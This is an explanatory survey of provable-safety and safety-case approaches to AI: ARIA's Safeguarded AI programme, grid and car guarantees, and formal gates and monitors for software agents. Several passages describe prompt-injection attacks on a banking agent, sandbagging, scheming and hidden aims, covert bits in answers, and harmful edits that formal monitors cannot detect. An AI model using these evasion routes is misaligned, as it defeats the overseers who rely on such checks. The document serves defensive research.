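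ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications work, which would have funded demonstrations in physical domains, but let the nine existing projects finish. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, replaced him as director and published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million to the mathematical toolkit and makes cybersecurity the first application.

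| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical toolkit | Models and proofs for controlling physical systems | Fully funded, and extended to software and hardware |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled |
| Physical applications | Two phases, leading to a demonstration | First phase only |
| Cybersecurity | No separate funding | Eight projects with £22 million |

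ARIA's main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes new projects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes projects organised in eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking the results in each. These attacks should provide better evidence than a proof alone, because an attacker can exploit whatever the specification leaves out. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

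### Results from grids and supply chains

The most detailed published result comes from SAGEflex, an Oxford project on coordinating batteries, heat pumps and other devices in homes. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists the project's aims, including test problems of increasing difficulty and a software platform that can run ARIA's gatekeeper.

In one output, *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) describe a training method. They trained 1,000 separate neural networks, one for each simulated home, on a standard test grid with 123 connection points. Each network uses only its own home's data and does not communicate with the others. Training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor and was three to five times faster than with comparable methods. On data not used in training, the networks' costs and violations of grid limits were among the lowest of the methods compared.

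Some limits hold automatically. If a battery contains E units of energy and the network commands charging power P for a time Δt at efficiency η, the next energy level is

E + ηPΔt, cut off at zero and at the battery's capacity

Suppose a 10 kWh battery holds 9.5 kWh and the network commands 3 kW for half an hour at 90% efficiency. The formula gives 10.85 kWh, but the battery stops charging at 10 kWh, and this limit prevents any command from overfilling it.

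The voltage in the street has no such cut-off, because it depends on every home at once. During training, the method calculates the voltages from the power-flow equations and adjusts the networks to reduce violations. This can make violations rare, but it doesn't prove an upper limit on how often they will happen. On the 2024 scales, the grid equations and voltage limits are at about level 3, while tests on unseen data put the verifier, which the gatekeeper was supposed to improve, at level 1 or 2.

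The supply-chain project is at an earlier stage. ARIA reports that the project's team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry, built mathematical models of their processes and is now working with industrial partners. A second Oxford project plans to use a probabilistic model checker to analyse AI that manages business processes. ARIA's accounts of these projects describe no gatekeeper in operation and no proved limit on harm. The programme has therefore produced useful models and controllers, but not yet the narrow success that its original argument depended on.

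### Four premises

In its first call for applications, ARIA expected a proof of concept to encourage others to replicate and scale the results across domains. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Methods that work in one domain transfer to others.
2. Models of separate parts of the world can be combined into larger models.
3. People can write specifications for the domains that matter.
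4. Verified systems remain competitive, so organisations use them.

If all four hold, many narrow guarantees could together provide broad protection. Ammann accepts that each application would be narrow and expects generality to come from a workflow that can produce many of them.

### Do the methods transfer?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that much of the cost comes only once. If a toolkit costs F to build and each domain then costs m, the average cost for k domains is

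F/k + m

Proof checkers, solvers and AI models that write proofs belong to F, and they seem to transfer well. Each domain's models and specifications belong to m. Railway data validation suggests that m can stay high even between similar domains, since SNCF needed another 2,500 rules for its main lines although engineers had already written thousands. AI could reduce m by drafting the rules, but people would still have to review them.

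Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom the 2024 paper thanks for his contributions, makes the more basic objection that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to show that they are important. A proof about a grid controller does little to show that anyone can guarantee a chatbot's behaviour.

Ammann largely accepts the limit. She considers the approach suitable for domains with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as grids and supply chains, and unpromising for chatbots. She argues that securing critical infrastructure would still reduce the damage that a hostile person or AI could do. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it is not an argument that the guarantees will become broad.

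ARIA's move to cybersecurity avoids the hardest test of transfer, which is whether the method works on physical systems with uncertain models. Hatfield-Dodds had already agreed that better software security would be valuable, although he did not regard it as an AI safety plan in itself. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can reduce the effort of producing proofs for important software, but it would provide much less evidence about such physical systems.

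### Can models be combined?

Dalrymple wanted a common language in which a model of an epidemic could connect to a model of the power grid, since a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Ammann compares the ambition with the relational model of 1970, which gave databases a common foundation.

Two models written in a common language can be connected, but their guarantees do not combine automatically. For example, a cable that can carry 500 kW might supply 100 homes, each with a car charger that draws 7 kW. Each charger can be safe on its own, but together they draw 700 kW. If each home is limited to 5 kW, the proof that the cable is safe follows from the 100 separate limits, but a home must charge slowly even when its neighbours are away. A rule that wasted less of the cable's capacity would need communication between the homes or a model of how people behave.

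Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He gives the example of machines that make DNA to order. He argues that proving such a machine never produces a dangerous virus would require predicting how a virus affects people, which would mean simulating a whole body at the molecular level.

Ammann replies that the model needs to be sound, not precise. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pairing lets the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 paper, proposes a simpler approach in which a biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else.

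Omohundro's version is much easier to prove because the machine no longer has to identify dangerous sequences. But the board must decide which sequences are safe, and the proof does not cover the board's mistakes. The list would also exclude new sequences until somebody had reviewed them, which could seriously burden research. Ammann's version needs less human review but depends on much more biology, and nobody has yet shown that the check is feasible.

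Hatfield-Dodds doubts that sound models of complicated systems can be specific enough to be useful. A model that allows anything to happen is always sound, but it cannot be used to prove any action safe. Ammann points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, and the robot still won 13 of its 29 matches against people, including every match against a beginner. She acknowledges that this approximation has no proven error bound. The robot is therefore good evidence that simplified models can be useful, but it does not show that they can also be sound.

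### Can people write the specifications?

The example specifications in the 2024 paper become less exact as they become broader. The specification for translating a program from C to Rust is that both versions behave the same and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. A medical assistant must diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the climate example calls for a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. An engineer could turn the first specification into a theorem, but the other two are goals on which doctors and governments would disagree.

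Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this difficulty, noting that people disagree about whether some cases count as "harm" and that a measurable substitute may stop matching what people want once an AI optimises for it. They suggest specifying the whole system instead of each component. For example, a car company can require the car not to hit anyone, without having to define what a person looks like in a picture. This makes the rule easier to write, but, as with the railway cameras, the car still has to detect people.

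ARIA also funded work on who should choose the limits. The six teams working on social questions in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* include one studying how to combine people's safety preferences and another studying public deliberation about specifications. Such work could settle how much risk is acceptable in running a grid, but it would not make a vague goal precise.

Critics also ask how a specification could prevent a clever AI from manipulating the people who read its answers. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information beyond the task. If k answers are acceptable, its choice can convey up to

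log₂(k + 1) bits

With 1,023 acceptable answers, this limit is ten bits, too few to carry much of a hidden message. A schedule for 1,000 batteries has far more acceptable versions, so the limit would be much weaker unless the specification also selected one of them. The idea suits mathematical questions with a single answer better than most practical planning.

### Will verified systems be competitive?

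Dalrymple's original thesis set a low bar for competitiveness. He assumed people expected guaranteed AI to need 30 years of research and to provide 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. In his simplified model, rival countries and companies would then have reason to agree to use powerful AI only with guarantees. These figures are all assumptions that ARIA has not measured.

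Guaranteed AI offering 6% of the value would lose to unconstrained AI in an open market, so the plan depended on the agreement. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international consensus on a gatekeeper was less likely. ARIA also said events had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. For AI in general, this is the weakest of the four premises.

The premise is more plausible where customers or regulators demand a guarantee. Railway suppliers, for example, cannot sell an interlocking without a safety case. According to the University of Oxford, a lack of safety guarantees has stopped grid operators from adopting the kind of learning that SAGEflex uses. A controller with a guarantee could therefore win customers that a slightly more efficient one without a guarantee could not. Proofs that take less work to produce, such as those that AI now writes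 for software, would make this easier.

Ammann adds that a checkable proof can help rivals who do not trust each other. A country might prove that a data centre had stayed below an agreed amount of computing without revealing what the centre computed. To rely on that proof, its rival would also need evidence that the measuring hardware was genuine and that no second data centre existed.

### The provably safe car

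The researcher David Manheim proposed a self-driving car as a narrower test. An untrusted AI would drive, while simple code, proved correct, would block any action that broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Conventional engineering analysis would cover failures of parts such as the brakes. Manheim initially wrote that if other road users also follow the rules, such a car will have accidents only when its sensors are wrong.

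A critic replied that the road may be slippery, that the software may misread the layout of a road even with accurate sensors, and that pedestrians do not follow RSS. Manheim changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents" and said that the conventional analysis included slippery roads. The revised claim is much easier to defend but less useful to pedestrians, because it does not rule out collisions in which the car is not at fault.

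RSS does include pedestrians. The car must be able to respond and brake while staying at least 50 centimetres from them. With the same response time, acceleration and braking as in the earlier RSS example, a car at speed v needs

0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/8 + 0.5 metres

to stop for a person standing in its path. The highest safe speed then depends on how close to the car a person might suddenly appear, for instance from behind a parked van:

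| Shortest distance at which a person may appear | Highest speed with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 45 km/h |
| 20 m | 35 km/h |
| 10 m | 22 km/h |
| 3 m | 8 km/h |

Another critic predicted that the proved code would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that the code mostly has to limit speed and check distances, which is simple. The table suggests that both are partly right. The check is easy to write, but on a street lined with parked cars it must either slow the car to walking pace or assume that nobody steps out. Human drivers routinely make that assumption, and the law often accepts it.

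The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich objected that safety in an open world cannot be proved. A self-driving car must detect when its perception is uncertain, including when it encounters things unlike anything in its training data. Its network can detect something new only if it represents that thing differently from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. The car must also predict how toddlers, deer and riders of newly invented scooters will move.

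Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but not as an objection to his narrower one. He compared the car to software proved free of certain flaws, which is worth having even though an attacker can still trick an employee into revealing a password. The comparison works for the driving rules, which engineers can prove separately, but less well for perception. The software's proof remains valid when an employee is tricked, but the car's distance check is meaningless if the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

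Every guarantee here depends on assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them, such as whether the brakes are performing as expected. Hatfield-Dodds therefore went too far in arguing that a monitor for unexpected events would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. A monitor is much less dependable for unfamiliar objects, where it faces the problem that Dietterich describes and that safe.trAIn also left open.

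Omohundro draws the opposite conclusion from the complexity of the world. In his view, a complicated system without a safety proof is probably unsafe, and powerful AI will find its weaknesses, so engineers should design systems simple enough to prove safe. Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridge building as a historical parallel. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridge designers succeeded with approximate models and generous margins, but they could also choose the materials and limit the load. Car makers have less control over operating conditions because they cannot choose who walks into the road.

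Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", which Manheim adopted, and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. For the car, lower speeds and barriers between the road and the pavement would remove some of the hardest assumptions. Dietterich also warned that assumptions can fail years after approval, for example when a company cuts the staff who investigate near misses, so somebody has to keep checking the assumptions while the cars are in service.

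## Safety cases for general-purpose models

A self-driving car has one job, but a general-purpose model such as Claude or ChatGPT may write a poem for one user, advise a patient and run commands on a company's servers within the same minute. Some developers have nonetheless borrowed the safety case from the railways to argue that their models are safe.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A general-purpose model is hard to specify in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of designing them beforehand. Further training or new tools can change those abilities. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know when the supplier changes it.

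People also disagree about which property to guarantee. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses an influential definition of catastrophic harm that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It asks whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level. Railway engineers avoid this question because they count a raised barrier as a hazard even if nobody is harmed.

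A safety case for a general-purpose model can assume very little about its users. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a text, which may come from a non-native speaker or from a plagiarist. If the text is identical in both cases, no checker that receives only the text can allow the first request and refuse the second.

A measured failure rate cannot justify confidence either, because the 3/T rule needs tests that resemble real use, and nobody knows what people will ask next year. Rare faults make this worse. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two systems that both fail seriously once in a million requests. The last row of the table shows what happens if engineers repair every fault they have seen without introducing new ones.

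| | Fewer, commoner faults | Many rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each fault appears once in | 100 million requests | 100 billion requests |
| Share seen after a billion requests | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Failures per million requests after repairs | Almost none | 0.99 |

They expect general-purpose models to resemble the second system, with minor failures becoming less frequent while serious ones hardly decline.

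### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. AI researchers began adapting them in earnest in 2024. They distinguish several kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. A control argument relies on the safeguards to prevent such harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave well even though it could do harm.

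Inability is the simplest of these. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such a case for a model in open-ended use, without claiming that it would be sufficient even for near-term systems. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work one out in detail for cyberattacks. The template comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which has since become the AI Security Institute. Its main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and the argument runs as follows:

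1. Attacks are either conventional or novel. Nobody can test for attacks that don't exist yet, so for novel ones the developer shows that it will watch for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In one, the model helps a technically minded non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
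3. Exercises stand in for the real attack. The model has to find a string of characters hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system.
4. The developer shows that the model, or a person using it, scores below the level of an apprentice.
5. The developer argues that the tests brought out everything the model can do.

Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises alone and 25% with the model, while apprentices solve 40%. The claim holds. If somebody then connects the model to better tools and non-experts reach 45%, the claim is false, although the model has not changed.

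Goemans and colleagues attach to the argument a list of reasons it might fail, which they call "defeaters". A developer under commercial pressure may choose exercises that its model does badly on. A hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators. The model may underperform on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Developers also have strong incentives not to take a profitable model offline.

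The weakest step is inferring that a model is harmless in the real world because it failed the exercises. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right way to ask. The template also assumes, without evidence, that deliberate underperformance and insufficient effort by the evaluators are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

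Testing the easiest attacks first can also mislead, because a model that fails at them may still succeed at harder ones, which a person usually would not. For example, a model may find a subtle flaw in a large program and then fail at something a novice finds simple.

The template treats every claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions assign probabilities. Confidence in the conclusion could then be much lower than confidence in each claim. If the conclusion depends on ten claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not.

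Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. Claude has found hundreds of bugs in open-source libraries, so the developer of a model like it would struggle to argue that the model cannot help anyone find weaknesses in software. The developer would have to rely on safeguards or restrict who can use the model.

### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York object that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the evidence. They want a model's safety case to start before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

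Their own example has the top-level goal that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers: a model that hides its real aims, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the example lists controls during development, at release and afterwards. Developers cannot remove all weapons-relevant knowledge from the training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, using people's ratings of its answers, and add further safeguards for the requests that still get through. Training on ratings can also make a model flatter its users, so a named "risk owner" must decide whether to accept that side effect.

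This is better organised than a case written at the last minute, but much of the evidence is the same. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Converting this into a hazard rate would require knowing how often situations like those in the tests arise in real use, and how often scheming then causes harm.

Two other proposals try to make omissions less likely. Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases and offer reusable patterns for common problems. One problem is that there may be no correct answer to test against. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. A supplier could argue that such a system does no worse than the existing process, but that process may never have had a safety assessment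 either.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides each phase of a car's development into six headings, such as people, methods and environment. A developer can use the headings as a checklist, but cannot use them to show that the list is complete. Goemans and colleagues call showing completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI.

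### Who uses these cases

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety frameworks, citing Anthropic's 2024 policy. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has published sketches and templates for them. The developers' commitments are voluntary, whereas operators of offshore oil and gas installations in Britain have had a legal duty to produce safety cases since 1992. The developers also set their own danger levels. Feakins and colleagues compare these levels to SILs, which are usually backed by industry standards.

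The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers may rely on codes of practice to show that they comply. Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer regulators to set goals and developers to argue in an assurance case that they have met those goals, because other industries learned from hard experience that assurance has to address the hazards of a specific system.

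Lee and colleagues propose an arrangement much like the railway's. Developers would build the safety case, a government body or accredited third party would check it, and a public-sector registry would keep each approved version. Without the outside check, developers would decide whether their own safety cases are good enough.

### Trusting the model as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby, who spent their careers on critical systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, doubt that anyone can currently give strong assurance for an AI model itself. They would surround the model with simpler parts that engineers can assure.

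Bloomfield and Rushby model their approach on the nuclear power station, which has three layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when conditions drift, making expensive shutdowns rare, and a shutdown system guarantees safety. The main safety claim rests only on the shutdown system. In a car, a separately developed AI system could monitor the AI driver, with conventional emergency braking behind both. Bloomfield and Rushby give the second AI system only modest credit because some situations are hard for every system.

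They suggest dividing the ODD into very small parts, or "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard, because simple guards tend to react late and crudely. One guard might use radar and emergency braking to protect a car in dense traffic, while another might use cameras to see further ahead on a motorway and reduce speed. Another component has to detect which guard applies, and it needs assurance too. They think this detection may be simple enough to do without AI.

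A general-purpose model has no ODD to divide, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it impossible to assure such a model without knowing the application. A product with a single purpose is easier to assure. For example, a medical adviser built on a general-purpose model never needs instructions for making a chemical weapon, so its builder can block requests for them. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer guards outside the model to "guardrails" trained into it, because an internal guardrail depends on the same interpretation of the situation as the behaviour it is meant to stop.

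Part of their reasoning now looks weaker. In 2025 they expected language models to fail frequently because the models don't represent the world explicitly, but Claude has since written most of the xv6 proof. That proof still relied on a separate checker, which supports their preference for external checks.

If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failure, Littlewood and Strigini give it only an even chance of surviving another n hours. Studying the design can justify more confidence. If engineers were already 95% sure from such a study that the system had no faults, then after the same n hours it has at least a 96% chance of surviving another 10n, even under the worst assumption about the remaining 5%. Nobody can be 95% sure that a language model has no faults, so its developer cannot use this argument.

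Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a truly existential risk might require a failure rate of around 10⁻¹². Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three trillion failure-free tests. They call current methods, which are mostly attempts by experts to make the model misbehave, "woefully incommensurate with the claimed seriousness of the risk". For the most critical aircraft systems, assurance typically costs more than development.

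### Exact rules for payments and bookings

A guard for a software agent has one great advantage over a guard for a car. When the agent proposes a payment, the recipient and the amount are exact values, so the guard does not need a camera or a neural network to find them. *ActGov* (2026) states the basic design:

the action runs ⟺ check(r, P) = allow

Here r is a structured record of the proposed action and its context, and P is the set of rules. The check always returns the same result for the same r and P.

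Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate such a policy into exact rules once, before the agent starts work. Simple checks then repair or reject faulty rules. In one draft, the rule "authenticate the user before any action" blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could proceed. The checks found structural faults in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop.

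The resulting gate decides in microseconds without consulting a model. In simulated customer service, it reduced the share of bookings, payments and other changes that broke the policy:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The gate enforces its compiled rules exactly, but some violations remain because those rules do not capture everything in the reference version of the policy.

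Yu and colleagues also tested a banking agent that read messages containing hidden instructions from an attacker. The attacker succeeded in 46.5% of tests without the gate and in none of the 288 tests with it, because the gate let the agent pay only people whom the user had named or had paid before. The same rule stopped the agent from paying a legitimate bill from a new supplier. In tests without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2% without the gate to 70.8% with it, but there were so few tasks that this difference could be due to chance.

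The information that reaches the gate matters as much as the rules. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from the user and from real tool results, never from the agent's own claims. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses formally verified policy code, but in its experiments a language model fills in the values the code checks. If that model wrongly reports that a recipient is approved, the verified code will allow the payment.

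### Following data through a computer

An agent that can run any command is harder to guard, because a harmless-looking script may send a file over the network. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a system, developed mainly at Google, that runs each command in an isolated layer on top of the real files. The system records what the command reads and writes, and holds back its network requests until the rules allow them. If the rules allow everything, the changes take effect; otherwise, the system discards them.

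Every file has a label, which carries over when its data is copied into another file. Suppose a company's inventory is "sensitive", a status report is "public", and only public files may go to an outside website. The agent uploads the report, which is allowed. It then copies the inventory into the report, which is also allowed but makes the report sensitive. If the agent repeats the original upload command, Tether blocks it.

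The rules are written in Lean, so a proof can cover every possible sequence of recorded actions. One of the seven properties that Sistla and colleagues proved is that secret data never reach the agent's working memory. Labels run from public through internal and sensitive to secret. Let T be the highest label of anything the agent has read. The invariant is

T ≤ sensitive

Reading something with label s changes T to the higher of T and s. The rules allow a file or network read only if s is at most sensitive, so T stays within the limit. No other action changes T, so the invariant holds by induction.

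The proof assumes the labels are right. If someone labels a password file "public", the agent may read and upload it, much as the train at La Milesse followed a wrong speed limit. The proof also assumes Tether correctly translates what the computer does into the actions the rules describe, which the team tested but did not prove.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some with a harmful side task, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model:

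| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules as text | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

Catching all 344 attacks shows only that Tether misses fewer than about 0.9% of such attacks, and only if future attacks resemble these. The developers also refined the rules by running them on the benchmarks' recordings, so Tether may do worse on new tasks. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one. Some of those blocks would still be reasonable, since most of the false alarms in the test came from agents editing protected files that their task did not mention.

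### Harms that the rules cannot express

The table includes only runs in which Tether can follow every action. Tether can block databases and background processes altogether, but it cannot yet track data through them. Better engineering could make this tracking possible.

A more basic limit is that some harmful actions look exactly like permitted ones. An agent with permission to edit a payment program can insert a flaw that sends money to the wrong account, and Tether records a write to a permitted file, just as it would for an honest edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28% of the runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other required a person or another model to judge the content, so no formal monitor of this kind could decide them. In 8 of the 288 attacks in the banking tests, the agent sent an attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before. This broke no rule, and the attacker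 did not receive the money, but the user had not asked for the payment.

A monitor that can only refuse actions also cannot make the agent finish its work. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice or talk someone into a bad investment without using a tool. The person who follows the advice then carries out the harmful action, so the monitor has no proposed action to check. Yu and colleagues exclude from their system any rules about what a model may say.
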